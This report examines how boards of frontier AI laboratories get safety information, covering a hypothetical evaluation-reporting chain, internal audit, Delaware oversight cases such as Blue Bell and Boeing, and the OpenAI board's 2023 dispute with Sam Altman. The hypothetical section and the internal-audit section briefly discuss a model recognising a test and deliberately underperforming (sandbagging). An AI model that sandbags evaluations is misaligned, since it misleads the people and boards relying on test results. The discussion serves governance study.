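# Board oversight and the accuracy of executive reporting at frontier AI laboratories

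## What a board oversees at an AI laboratory and how it gets its information

A frontier AI laboratory is a company that develops the most capable general-purpose AI models. Examples are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Each of these companies answers, directly or through a parent company, to a board of directors, which appoints, supervises and can normally dismiss the chief executive. At some laboratories the board also has a say in safety decisions that few other boards have faced, such as whether to release a model that might help a criminal break into a hospital's computers. Directors do not test models themselves, so they rely on test results and on information from executives and staff. If that information is wrong, late or incomplete, even a careful board can approve something it would otherwise have refused.

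The problem came to wide attention in November 2023, when OpenAI's directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and some of them then had to resign after protests inside and outside the company. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023), Jonas Schuett, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, cites press reports that the directors felt Altman had withheld important information and even lied to them. He advises caution about those reports because many details were not public, and he concludes only that a gap in knowledge between directors and executives can have very large consequences.

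### Directors, committees and management

The chief executive and the other executives who run the company make up its management. They decide what to train, whom to hire, how much time to allow for testing and when to ship a product, and they prepare most of what the board reads. The board sets strategic priorities and oversees risk, and courts can in some circumstances hold directors liable for failing to monitor it. Much of the detailed work is done by committees, small groups of directors who examine one area more closely than the full board can. An audit committee, for example, oversees the accounts. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), made up of directors of its nonprofit parent, oversees safety across the company.

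SpaceX, which has owned xAI since February 2026, filed its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public. The filing gives a typical description of how a board and management divide responsibility for risk. The board concentrates on the most significant risks and the processes for handling them, while management has "direct responsibility" for assessing and controlling the risks. The managers who assess a risk are therefore the same people whose handling of it the board is supposed to supervise.

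Most directors who are not executives work part-time, and Schuett argues that this makes them dependent on executives, who "might only tell the board what they think it wants to hear". Economists call this a principal-agent problem, in which the principal (here the board) carries the responsibility while the agent (here management) does the work and knows more about it. Working more hours would help directors only partly, because a director who suspects that a summary leaves something out usually has to ask its author for the rest. This dependence explains the interest in independent channels, which bring information to the board without passing through management.

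### From a test result to a board decision

In a hypothetical example, a laboratory's policy requires extra safeguards for any model that succeeds in at least 15% of its attempts to break into a simulated company network. Staff run the test 50 times and the model succeeds 4 times, a rate of 8%.

The measurement is already wrong. In 25 of the 50 runs, a login tool that the model needed had crashed, so the model could not have succeeded. Without those runs, the rate is 4 in 25, or 16%, just above the line. But with only 25 valid runs, a conventional 95% confidence interval stretches from about 6% to about 35%, so the test did not settle the question. Schuett also points out that developers may never test for a given capability, and that it is often unclear how much a laboratory test reveals about a model's behaviour in the real world.

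Next, a team has to decide what the 8% means. The people who evaluate a model during training are often the ones building it, and Schuett expects their wish to ship quickly to influence how they interpret a worrying result, "consciously or not". In the invented case, the team notices that the model gave up early in many runs and attributes this to lack of skill. The model may instead have recognised the test and held back, which researchers call sandbagging, but the team cannot tell which happened from the success rate alone.

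Two days later an engineer finds that the tool crashed and posts a note in the team's chat. The team leader plans to repeat the test next month, but nobody tells the laboratory's central safety group, so the warning goes no higher. Passing a warning up to someone with authority to act on it is called escalation. Here it fails even though nobody has hidden anything and the team has sent up its results, as the laboratory's rules require.

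The safety group is the counterpart of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG), a body of internal safety leaders that assesses models and advises management. The safety group receives findings on a dozen risks and condenses them into two pages. The line on network attacks reads "8%, below threshold", and the number of runs and the early exits go into an appendix. An executive, who has twenty minutes with the board, reduces the two pages to one slide stating that all severe-risk tests passed and that the launch is on the 14th. Because the launch date appears beside the result, the directors are in effect deciding whether they have grounds for a delay, and a delay is harder to justify than a request for more evidence.

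A director asks whether the safety group agreed with the result. It did, so the executive truthfully answers yes, and the board approves the launch. Everyone involved could defend what they said, yet the directors now believe that the model is well below a threshold it may have crossed. To discover the error, a director would have had to ask how many of the 50 runs were valid, and nothing in the board papers would have prompted that question. A faulty test can also exaggerate a danger, but people will probably recheck a warning that could delay a launch, whereas they may not recheck a reassuring result.

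### Deception, omission, overconfidence and misplaced trust

The same slide could reach the same invented board for different reasons. The executive might deliberately deceive the directors by telling them that every run was clean, even though she knows about the crashed tool and the 16%, because she wants the launch. Or she might know about the tool and not mention it, while everything she does say is true. Such an omission is much harder to judge afterwards, because an investigator has to establish that she knew about the tool, that she understood why it mattered and that it was her job to tell the board.

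In a third invented version, she has read everything, including the appendix, and sincerely believes the model is harmless because the last three were. Her report is honest but overconfident. In a fourth invented version, she has read nothing. An AI system went through the test logs and wrote the summary, and nobody opened the logs because its previous twenty summaries were fine. That is unwarranted trust in a machine, and a director trusts a person in the same way when he skips the appendix because the chief scientist, who is usually right, nodded during the presentation.

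These distinctions matter because the remedies differ. A confidential reporting line for staff can expose deception, but it does little against honest overconfidence, since nobody is keeping a secret. If a written rule requires invalid test runs to be reported to the board, leaving them out is a clear breach rather than a debatable omission. Having people with no stake in the launch repeat the test would catch the error in all four versions. Real disputes often mix these kinds, and a director can often show that a statement was false but much less often what the speaker believed when making it.

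### Who chooses the directors

A board's power to act on accurate information depends on who appoints its members and whom they can remove. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI Group PBC, the company that runs OpenAI's business, and has appointed its directors since a restructuring in October 2025. A PBC, or public benefit corporation, is a for-profit company whose directors must balance a stated public purpose against shareholders' interests. The SSC is a committee of the Foundation's board, so the company's staff must report safety findings to the nonprofit above it.

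Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, but its outside check is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects part of the board and has no financial stake in the company. In both designs, someone other than the investors picks directors. Neither design by itself gives those directors information, so even an excellent director may see the same slides as everyone else.

The remaining laboratories belong to larger companies with powerful founders. Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet, Google's parent, and Meta runs its own laboratory. Both companies have dual-class shares, in which some shares carry more votes than others, and SpaceX adopted a more extreme version (The Next Web, 2026). In its June 2026 filing, SpaceX planned one vote for each Class A share, the kind on sale to the public, and ten for each Class B share. Class B holders would also elect 51% of the directors. Elon Musk, who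 holds the controlling block, would be chief executive, chief technical officer and chairman, and only a majority vote of the Class B shares could remove him from the board or those posts.

Fortune (2026) reported on a letter in which investors put Elon Musk's share of the votes at SpaceX at 79%, against 42% of the equity, and observed that he could be removed from his job only if he voted for it. CII (2026), which represents institutional investors, objected in a second letter that the special voting rights had no expiry date. SpaceX says that five of its eight planned directors count as independent under the stock exchange's rules. But those rules concern a director's ties to the company and do not give independent directors any power over the man who controls it. If directors of such a company found that the chief executive had misled them, they could object, resign or try to persuade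 him, but they could not dismiss him.

One advantage of founder control is that a founder with a secure majority can delay a product without fearing a shareholder revolt. Ownership also does not seem to determine how outsiders rate a company's safety work. *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), published by the advocacy group Future of Life Institute, gave Anthropic the highest overall grade. Meta and xAI both have a dominant founder, but Meta rose from sixth place to fourth while xAI fell from fourth to seventh, with a failing grade.

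### Who reviews safety at Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

According to Google's *Progress Report* (2026), a Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind approves model releases. Members of Alphabet's board sit with senior managers on a separate AGI Futures Council. The Council makes recommendations to the board and management on the long-term opportunities and risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work.

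Two more groups work inside Google DeepMind. The company's *Responsibility & Safety* page describes a Responsibility and Safety Council, co-chaired by its chief operating officer, that checks projects against Google's AI principles. Google DeepMind (2025) says its AGI Safety Council, led by co-founder Shane Legg, analyses risks and recommends safety measures.

It is less clear how these bodies fit into the company's formal safety policy. Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model that has reached one of the policy's danger levels can be released only after "the appropriate governance function" has found the remaining risk acceptable. That function may well be the Launch Review forum. The policy's governance section is a single paragraph that describes responsibilities as clear at all levels of the organisation but does not identify who holds them. In the commentary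 *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside reviewer welcomed much of the updated policy but called this section "thin" and saw little external accountability.

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which the company updated in April 2026, is more specific and puts two people in charge of the process. The Director of Alignment and Risk runs the risk assessments and writes the public reports on them, under the Chief AI Officer's supervision. The two assign the model a risk level before safeguards are in place. After safeguards are added and reviewers have assessed the remaining risk, either of them may request more tests, require more safeguards or approve the model, although a later passage makes deployment subject to the Chief AI Officer's approval. An internal governance function periodically reviews the company's risk management. The framework describes the board's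 role in one sentence, on its oversight of "product and regulatory compliance".

This arrangement gives outsiders two named people to hold responsible, which is an advantage over an unnamed function, but it also makes the same people responsible for assessment and approval. Meta is developing a procedure for staff to report breaches of the framework, anonymously if they wish, with protection against retaliation. The reports will go to the governance function, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk. An employee who thinks the Director misjudged a test would therefore be sending the complaint to the Director, among others, and the description of the procedure includes no direct route to the board.

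xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) commits the company to proceed with a model only if it finds the risks acceptable. The final decision is to reflect "an overall judgment" on all the evidence, including how reliable the tests were. In the passages on accepting risk, the decision-maker is simply "xAI". For incidents, the company assigns "risk owners" who are responsible for reducing particular risks and watching for emergencies, and it lists escalation by employees among its sources of warning. At the parent company, SpaceX planned two board committees, one for audit and one for pay and nominations. The audit committee's duties cover the accounts and compliance with the law, which could bring in AI safety rules where those exist. Neither committee's listed duties mention the safety of AI models as such, but the board is free to create further committees.

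### Three lines of defence and the case for internal audit

Meta describes its system as a "Lines of Defense" model. The model is standard in finance, and most listed companies use some form of it. Schuett proposed it for AI companies in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022) and developed the third line in his later paper. The first line is the people who make the product, who are primarily responsible for its risks. The second line, which includes compliance departments and central safety groups, supplies expertise and challenges the first. The third line is internal audit, a team that takes no part in running the business and reports directly to the board, usually to its audit committee. Outside auditors and regulators are separate from all three lines.

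"Internal audit" is a technical term here and covers only some of the checks a company carries out on itself. Schuett explains that a chief risk officer tells the board how large a risk is, while a chief audit executive tells it how far to trust that report, which may, for example, rest on a flawed method. In the invented laboratory above, the second line gave the directors the 8% figure. A third line would have checked how the company arrived at it and would have had a fair chance of finding the 25 crashed runs.

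Schuett sees three uses for such a team at an AI developer. The first is to find weak practices, by examining how staff choose their tests, sitting in on the meetings where they interpret the results, and checking whether the company follows its own safety policy. Such policies have included promises to pause if safeguards fall short, and because a pause is extremely costly, the staff involved have a strong incentive to conclude that the safeguards are fine. The second use is to give the board a more accurate picture. The third is to serve as a contact for whistleblowers, who could raise a concern outside the management hierarchy without taking sensitive information out of the company.

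Using public information up to 2024, Schuett found no sign that any frontier developer had an internal audit function, a chief risk officer or a board committee for risk. That has since partly changed, as OpenAI has its SSC and Meta has a governance function that reviews risk management. However, Meta does not describe this function as reporting directly to the board, the defining feature of a third line.

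Schuett acknowledges that internal audit adds friction and could delay a release by weeks or months. He also notes that senior managers often find informal ways to influence auditors who are independent on paper, and that few people know both auditing and AI. More checking is not always better, because uncoordinated reviewers can tire directors with reports and still leave gaps in coverage. Schuett concedes that it is hard to tell what, if anything, an internal audit team would have changed at OpenAI in 2023.

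The most serious difficulty is probably how to audit frontier AI. Schuett cites studies from other industries that link internal audit with stronger controls and better fraud prevention. But a financial auditor can compare the books with an accepted accounting standard, whereas methods for auditing frontier AI did not exist when he wrote, and he expected any that appeared to become outdated quickly. An auditor can find that a tool crashed in half the runs, but may be no better placed than the team that ran the test to determine whether a model underperformed on purpose, which is a research question.

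*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025), a later paper, discusses four practical design choices: what auditors should cover beyond tests of individual models, how much technical information they may see, whether they should come from inside or outside the company, and how often they should report. Outside auditors are more independent, but using them gives more people access to company secrets. An annual audit can miss several model releases. The paper also presents internal audit as a way for companies to meet their risk-assessment duties under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Schuett left the question of how well internal audit works to future research, once a first developer has tried it. Until then, the case for it rests on analogy with banks and other listed companies, and on the fairly strong argument that someone who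 did not write a safety report should tell the board how reliable it is.

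## The legal duty of directors to monitor safety: the Blue Bell and Boeing rulings

Almost all the leading AI developers are Delaware companies, according to Stanford Law School's *The Ungovernable Machine*, so Delaware law largely determines when their directors are liable for failing to monitor safety. The modern duty of oversight comes from a 1996 decision about Caremark, a healthcare company, and lawyers call suits over breaches of it Caremark claims. Directors can be liable if they make no effort to set up a system for bringing important risks to the board, or if they have such a system and consciously ignore the serious warnings ("red flags") it produces.

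On either route, shareholders must show bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they were not doing their job. Even gross carelessness is not enough. This is because since *Stone v. Ritter* (2006) the Delaware courts have treated oversight as part of directors' duty of loyalty to the company, which they breach by deliberate neglect and not by poor judgment. A company's charter can exempt directors from damages for careless decisions, but not for breaching this duty.

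The claim belongs to the company, so its board would normally decide whether to sue. Because a board is unlikely to sue its own members, shareholders can bring a derivative suit on the company's behalf, with any damages going to the company. To do so without first asking the board, they must usually show, with specific facts, that a majority of the directors face a substantial likelihood of liability. They must show this before they have any right to question witnesses. According to Today's General Counsel's *Delaware Court Blocks Discovery to Support Demand Futility in Boeing Suit* (2025), they must rely instead on the books and records that Delaware law lets them inspect. Many claims fail at this stage, and Delaware judges still repeat the Caremark decision's remark that this is "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" on which to win.

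### Blue Bell: reports that stopped at management

In early 2015, Blue Bell Creameries, a large American ice cream maker, had an outbreak of listeria bacteria that killed three people. The company recalled all its products, shut every plant and laid off over a third of its workforce, as the Delaware Supreme Court's *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) recounts. Jack Marchand, a shareholder, inspected the company's records and sued. According to VanHofwegen's case brief, *Marchand v. Barnhill*, management received ten listeria reports in the year before the outbreak. Marchand alleged that none of them reached the board, whose minutes for that year never mentioned them.

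A lower court dismissed the suit against Blue Bell's directors, but the Delaware Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision in June 2019 (Atkins and Lockwood, *Director Independence and Oversight Obligation in Marchand v. Barnhill*, 2019). The court called food safety "mission critical" for a company that sells ice cream. Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) identifies the basis of the claim as the directors' alleged failure to set up reasonable monitoring of food safety. Management's knowledge of the listeria did not help the directors, because the duty concerns what reaches the board.

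The ruling only allowed the suit to continue. At this stage, courts assume the plaintiff's specific allegations are true, and the justices did not decide whether the directors had acted in bad faith.

### Boeing in 2021: a board without its own source of safety information

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software called MCAS pushed the nose down in response to a single faulty sensor. Shareholders sued, and Zurn (2021), in *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*, took the facts, which were never tested at trial, from their complaint and the company documents it relied on.

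According to that account, no committee of Boeing's board was responsible for aircraft safety before the crashes. The Audit Committee handled risk in general, but never discussed the safety of the 737 MAX between the start of the plane's development and its grounding. Safety was not a regular item at board meetings, and the monthly reports from the chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, did not cover it. Staff could take concerns to an internal Safety Review Board, but it had no link to the directors. In the summer of 2018 a senior manager at the 737 MAX plant warned a superior that he was hesitant to put his own family on a Boeing aircraft, but the directors did not hear of the warning.

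Muilenburg did not write to the board until a week after the first crash, when he sent a half-page email that described the fleet as safe and did not mention MCAS. When the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Boeing had withheld information about the system from airlines and pilots, he told the directors that the article was "categorically false". The board's first call about the crash was optional, and there are no minutes of it. At its December meeting, the board spent five minutes on a legal memo that covered the crash among other matters. In February 2019, about two weeks before the second crash, it decided to put off any internal investigation, probably until regulators had finished theirs.

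Zurn, a judge of Delaware's Court of Chancery, found that the shareholders had adequately alleged both kinds of failure, the missing reporting system and the ignored warning. According to Weil's *Boeing Decision Underscores Need for Board Oversight* (2021), she also thought it reasonable to infer that if the documents Boeing handed over contained nothing to clear the directors, no such information existed. A board that discusses safety without recording it therefore takes a legal risk.

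If the allegations are right, Muilenburg gave the directors a misleading picture. They might have argued that he deceived them, but that did not get the case dismissed. The directors had no regular way to learn about aircraft safety except from management, and after a crash that killed everyone on board, they waited for management's updates. Muilenburg later acknowledged that better information would have supported grounding the aircraft soon after the first crash.

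The court dismissed the claims against Boeing's officers on procedural grounds because the shareholders had not shown that the board was unfit to pursue them. The parties settled the case against the directors in November 2021, and the court approved the settlement in March 2022. The company received $237.5 million, and the terms included a board committee for aerospace safety, a separate chair and chief executive, and a commitment to have at least three directors with relevant expertise.

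### Boeing in 2026: why a working system usually defeats a claim

In January 2024 a door plug, a panel covering an unused exit, blew off a Boeing 737 MAX at about 15,000 feet. Workers had removed its four bolts to repair some rivets, and had not put the bolts back or recorded removing them. Shareholders sued again, and the same judge dismissed the case in August 2026 (Zurn, 2026, *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*).

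The board's records now showed that directors had discussed aircraft safety at every meeting and that the new committee had met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024. Reports of significant incidents were supposed to reach directors within 24 hours or as soon as practicable. The shareholders filled 95 pages with problems from this reporting. Zurn wrote that "if everything is a red flag, then nothing is," and treated most of the problems as evidence that the system worked.

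Yim, Cohen and Weiden's *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers* sets out what Zurn required of a red flag. The directors must have seen it, it must show a need to act so clear that ignoring it implies a conscious disregard of duty, and it must concern misconduct similar to what caused the harm. Routine business risks do not count. The board had read for years that staff were failing to certify and record manufacturing steps properly, which seems similar to the missing record of the bolts. But Zurn found that management was working on the problem and reporting its efforts, although those efforts had brought no meaningful improvement.

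Directors can meet the duty even if the remedy they oversee fails, as long as they sincerely try to fix the problem. This protects honest boards from being judged in hindsight, and it avoids punishing companies for reporting a lot to their directors. But it also means that the duty does much more to ensure that safety reports exist than that they are accurate.

Some active boards still face claims. In *Brewer v. Turner* (2025), a former lawyer at Regions Bank had warned the directors that the bank's overdraft fees broke federal rules. The board looked into the warning but allegedly let the fees continue for a year and a half while it planned how to replace the revenue. The court allowed the claim to proceed. Yim and colleagues think the 2026 Boeing ruling took a narrower approach, but they accept that the cases differ because nothing suggested that Boeing's board had deliberately delayed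 complying with the law.

### Officers, and changes to Delaware law

In January 2023 the Court of Chancery extended the duty to executives when it declined to dismiss a claim against the former head of human resources at McDonald's over alleged sexual misconduct and a wider failure of workplace culture. Officers must make a good-faith effort to gather information within their own area and report red flags to the board. This duty would fall on the executive in the last section's invented laboratory who knew about the crashed tool and kept it from the directors. Shareholders would still have to prove bad faith. They would also face the obstacle that ended the officer claims at Boeing, because an honest board that she had misled would be fit to sue her itself.

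Delaware also amended its corporation statute in 2025. One change gives some protection to deals in which directors or controlling shareholders have a conflict of interest. Sidley's *Strayed from the Path* reports that the Delaware Supreme Court upheld this change in February 2026, and that in June the Court of Chancery read it as strengthening the presumption that directors are disinterested if the board has found them independent under stock exchange rules. This probably matters little for oversight claims, which usually depend on the directors' own exposure to liability. A second change could matter more because it limits most shareholder inspection requests to formal records such as minutes and board papers, whereas several of the most damaging facts in the 2021 Boeing case came from emails.

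### Applying the test to an AI laboratory

A court would first have to decide whether the safety of AI models is mission critical for the company that makes them. Stanford Law School's analysis, which concerns AI systems that improve themselves, calls this plausible but notes that no court has ruled on it. Blue Bell faced an immediate physical danger and established food regulation. By contrast, when shareholders of the software company SolarWinds sued over a cyberattack on its customers, the Court of Chancery treated cybersecurity as a business risk and dismissed the claim. According to NACD's *Artificial Intelligence*, the court wanted a breach of actual law before it would hold directors liable for such a risk.

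California's SB 53 may now supply some of that law. It requires developers of the largest models to publish a framework for handling catastrophic risks and to send the state summaries of their risk assessments. Stanford Law School cautions that a missed report would not by itself prove that the directors acted in bad faith. Claims about customers who misuse a model could be weaker still. *Sidley Discusses Limits to Caremark Claims* (Sultanian, 2026) describes a recent ruling that directors' duty of oversight covers compliance inside the company, not the detection of misconduct by third parties, although that case was about a failed investment.

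Legal writers broadly agree on what a board-level reporting system for AI should contain. For companies that use AI, Oxford Law Blogs (2026) lists a manager with clear responsibility, regular reports to the board or a committee, periodic review of the system's limitations, and a credible way to escalate anomalies. Stanford Law School also recommends a single file for directors on how the company logs changes to its systems, which changes need human approval, and how it would respond to an incident. Directors may rely on experts, but Matera (2026) warns in *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that they must periodically reconsider whether that reliance is still reasonable.

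OpenAI's SSC resembles the committee that Boeing created after the crashes, at least in form. Meta's published framework describes no regular safety report to the board, which is closer to Boeing's practice before the crashes. Meta's directors may well receive reports that the framework does not mention, however.

The directors of the invented laboratory would almost certainly escape liability, because they received a safety report and questioned it. A claim against them would be much stronger if they had never set up a way to receive reports on dangerous capabilities, or if they had read that half the test runs were invalid and approved the launch knowing that it would breach a legal duty.

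### Public benefit status and who can sue

Anthropic and OpenAI Group PBC are public benefit corporations, and their directors owe the same duty of oversight as those of other Delaware companies. This status adds a duty to balance interests, including those of people whom the company's conduct materially affects. The balancing duty gives directors more freedom to delay a profitable launch, but it gives the public no right to sue if they don't. Courts will generally accept a balancing decision that is informed, disinterested and not wholly unreasonable. Because the decision must be informed, shareholders might have grounds to challenge one based on plainly inadequate board papers.

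Ordinarily, only shareholders can bring a derivative suit. One share is enough for an oversight claim if the holder owned it at the time of the alleged failure. To enforce the balancing duty, shareholders need 2% of the stock or, at a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. Anthropic priced its initial public offering at $83 a share in November 2026, according to a *Financial Times* headline listed on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. At that price, about 24,000 shares would meet the $2 million threshold, but investors who bought in the offering generally could not sue over anything that happened earlier. The OpenAI Foundation has no shareholders, and its main outside check is the state attorneys general, who attached conditions to OpenAI's restructuring.

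Meta's directors and officers faced a Caremark trial that began in July 2025 and may have been the first to involve a director of a public company. Shareholders sought $8 billion, but the case concerned users' privacy, not AI safety. In November 2026 the CLS Blue Sky Blog listed a fiduciary suit over Meta's plan to raise capital for AI, which appears to be about financing. Stanford Law School wrote of self-improving AI that "No case has yet been brought", in an undated article online by mid-August 2026. There is no clear record of an oversight claim against a frontier developer over AI safety between then and December 2026, although a recent complaint could have gone largely unnoticed.

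## OpenAI's board and Sam Altman, 2022–2023: what directors say they were not told

OpenAI's directors depended on their chief executive, Sam Altman, for information about safety, much as Boeing's directors had depended on theirs before the two crashes. By the autumn of 2023, most of OpenAI's directors had stopped believing Altman, and the board dismissed him on 17 November. He returned as chief executive five days later, and three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him lost their seats.

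OpenAI was then a nonprofit whose board controlled a for-profit subsidiary. Three of the six directors worked for the company: Altman, chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and president Greg Brockman, who chaired the board. The independent directors were technology executive Adam D'Angelo, AI policy researcher Helen Toner, and technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley. Sutskever joined those three in voting to dismiss Altman.

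Much of the evidence comes from a lawsuit filed in 2024 by Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now controls a competitor. He claimed that Altman and Brockman had betrayed the nonprofit's mission in order to enrich insiders. His lawyers also cited the board's dismissal of Altman to attack his honesty. They questioned Sutskever under oath before the trial, on 1 October 2025, and much of his testimony is public as *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*. In May 2026, a jury in Oakland, California, heard from him, Toner, McCauley and others.

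Some of these witnesses have interests of their own. Sutskever and Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, have each founded an AI company since leaving. Sutskever still held a stake in OpenAI when he gave his deposition, and thought OpenAI was probably paying his lawyers.

### The launch of ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Toner testified that the directors learned of the launch from social media and that she was "used to the board not being ... informed about things", according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026). Shivon Zilis, another director at the time, supported her, testifying that the board "voiced extreme concern" about a release "without any semblance of board communication", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,'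 distrust* (2026). Zilis is hardly a neutral witness, since she now works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him, but Toner had made the same complaint publicly two years earlier.

OpenAI did not respond when Fortune (2024) asked for comment on Toner's allegations. Still, there is a reasonable defence of Altman's silence about the ChatGPT launch. ChatGPT began as a free research preview, built on a type of model that OpenAI already sold to developers, and boards do not normally approve every product. Unless the directors had a rule requiring notice of launches, Altman broke no rule by not telling them. Toner also said she was used to such silence, which suggests that the board had tolerated it for some time.

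### Safety reviews of GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo

Giving directors false information is more serious than withholding information from them. In the 2024 interview, on the TED AI Show podcast, Toner said that Altman had on several occasions given the board inaccurate information about the few formal safety processes OpenAI had. One of these was the Deployment Safety Board (DSB), a joint committee of OpenAI and its largest investor, Microsoft, that reviewed models before release. The DSB was separate from the board of directors.

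The clearest example comes from a March 2025 *Wall Street Journal* article by Keach Hagey, which Musk's lawyer showed to Sutskever as an exhibit. Hagey wrote that in late 2022 Altman told the directors that the DSB had approved three contentious additions to GPT-4, OpenAI's next model, but that when Toner asked for proof, she found it had approved only one. This allegation should be among the easiest to settle, because it depends on whether the DSB approved each addition. But even a proven error would not show what Altman believed when he spoke. He may have relied on a colleague who was wrong, or confused an ongoing review with a finished one.

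The allegation about GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of the model, is weaker than it first appears. In 2023, Sutskever wrote the independent directors a long memo with a section headed "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB", referring to Murati and Jason Kwon, an OpenAI executive. At the trial, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026), Musk's lawyer Steven Molo contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one.

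Molo put this to David Schizer, an expert on nonprofit governance whom Musk's side was paying $1,500 an hour. Schizer said a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. His answer assumed Molo's facts were true, and it was not his role to verify them. In his deposition, Sutskever said he did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the DSB, or whether Altman had supported or opposed a review. "In hindsight, I realize that I didn't know it," he said of Altman's position. The screenshots in that section of the memo had all come from Murati, and Sutskever had not spoken to Kwon.

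### The test of GPT-4 in India

Hagey also wrote that Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India before the model's release without the DSB's approval. The independent directors found out when an employee told one of them after a long board meeting in which neither Altman nor Brockman had mentioned the test. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz also covered the India test in a 2026 *New Yorker* investigation of Altman's trustworthiness. Zvi discusses their investigation at length in *OpenAI #16*.

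These accounts come from journalists and deserve less weight than the sworn testimony about ChatGPT. It also matters when Altman learned of the test. If he knew before the meeting, he left out information the directors needed, because a partner had bypassed the committee they relied on for safety. If he did not know, people lower down at OpenAI or at Microsoft failed to escalate the matter. Altman rejected the trial testimony that depicted him as dishonest, but his general denial does not establish when he learned of the test. In either case, the directors found out about it through a chance conversation.

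### The OpenAI Startup Fund

The OpenAI Startup Fund invests in young AI companies. Toner said in 2024 that Altman had not told the board he owned the fund, although he constantly presented himself as an independent director with no financial interest in OpenAI. Hagey reported the company's reply that Altman held the fund under a temporary arrangement because it was quicker to set up that way, and that he took no fees or profits from it. OpenAI removed him as the fund's owner in 2024.

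The allegation and the reply can both be true, because someone can legally own a fund without earning anything from it. The directors still had good reason to want to know about the ownership, since whoever controls such a fund can influence which companies receive its money, and some of those companies may do business with OpenAI. If Altman considered the ownership a formality, he may not have thought he needed to disclose it. A written rule that directors must declare every legal interest, whether or not it pays them, would have made clear that he did.

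At the trial, Musk's lawyers also pointed to OpenAI's dealings with companies in which Altman has a financial stake, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*. These include the payments company Stripe, the chip maker Cerebras and the fusion company Helion, whose board he had chaired until recently. Altman said in a November 2026 interview that his decision not to hold shares in OpenAI had been "a mistake" because it confused people, according to Infobae's *Altman dijo que quienes dejaron OpenAI para crear laboratorios rivales* (2026). A chief executive without shares in his own company can still have conflicts of interest through his other investments.

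### Conflicting accounts given to executives

Murati and Sutskever both addressed this allegation from their own experience. In recorded testimony, Murati said that Altman would tell one colleague one thing and another "completely the opposite". Khaleej Times reported that she said he had at times deceived her and others, set executives against one another and undermined her as technology chief. Sutskever testified that Altman had told him and another senior researcher, Jakub Pachocki, conflicting things about how the company would be run.

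OpenAI's lawyer asked Sutskever whether he perceived that as lying. Sutskever's own lawyer objected, and Sutskever never answered. The question is fair because a manager who hates conflict or hasn't made up his mind may also tell two people what each wants to hear. One example in the memo was more about indecision than deceit. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, had wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired, and Sutskever blamed Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting these conditions. Two senior people gave first-hand evidence that Altman's accounts conflicted, but there is much less evidence about whether he meant to deceive.

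In October 2023 Toner co-published a paper that compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavourably with Anthropic's. She told the TED AI Show that Altman then lied to other directors to try to push her off the board. Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member* noted that her account matched earlier reports in the *New York Times* and the *Wall Street Journal*, although those reports may have had some of the same sources.

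Sutskever's deposition complicates Toner's account without contradicting it. He considered her paper "not far from obviously inappropriate" for an OpenAI director to publish. Sutskever, who would soon vote with Toner against Altman, had discussed with Altman the idea of asking her to leave, and had supported it at least at one point. Altman may well have misrepresented other directors' views, but he was not the only one who wanted her to leave.

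### The memo and how far the directors checked it

Toner testified that the decision to remove Altman began when Sutskever came to her with his concerns about him (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). Sutskever had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year, but it had not seemed feasible. He said he was waiting for a board whose majority was "not obviously friendly with Sam", and a series of departures in 2023 produced one.

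Toner said in an interview that two executives told the board in October 2023 that they could not trust Altman (Zeff, 2024, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman created a culture of 'psychological abuse'*). The independent directors had asked Sutskever for supporting screenshots, a request he thought had most likely come from D'Angelo. He compiled a 52-page document that began by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. He also wrote a memo criticising Brockman.

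Sutskever sent the memo only to the three independent directors, in a disappearing email, because he feared a leak. He kept it from Altman because he thought Altman "would just find a way to make them disappear", referring to the discussions about Altman's conduct. He wanted to inform the directors, but he also thought they should dismiss Altman.

The directors now had an independent channel into the company, but much of the information they received through it came from one person. Sutskever testified that most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, went through the memo with him and asked what he had checked. He had written that Altman was pushed out of Y Combinator, the start-up investor he used to run, for similar behaviour. Murati had told Sutskever this after hearing it from Brad Lightcap, another OpenAI executive, and Sutskever had not asked Lightcap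 about it. He had also written that Stripe had "essentially fired" Brockman, which he had heard from Murati and had not checked with Brockman. He had fully believed Murati, and he told Eddy that it "didn't occur" to him to speak to the people he named.

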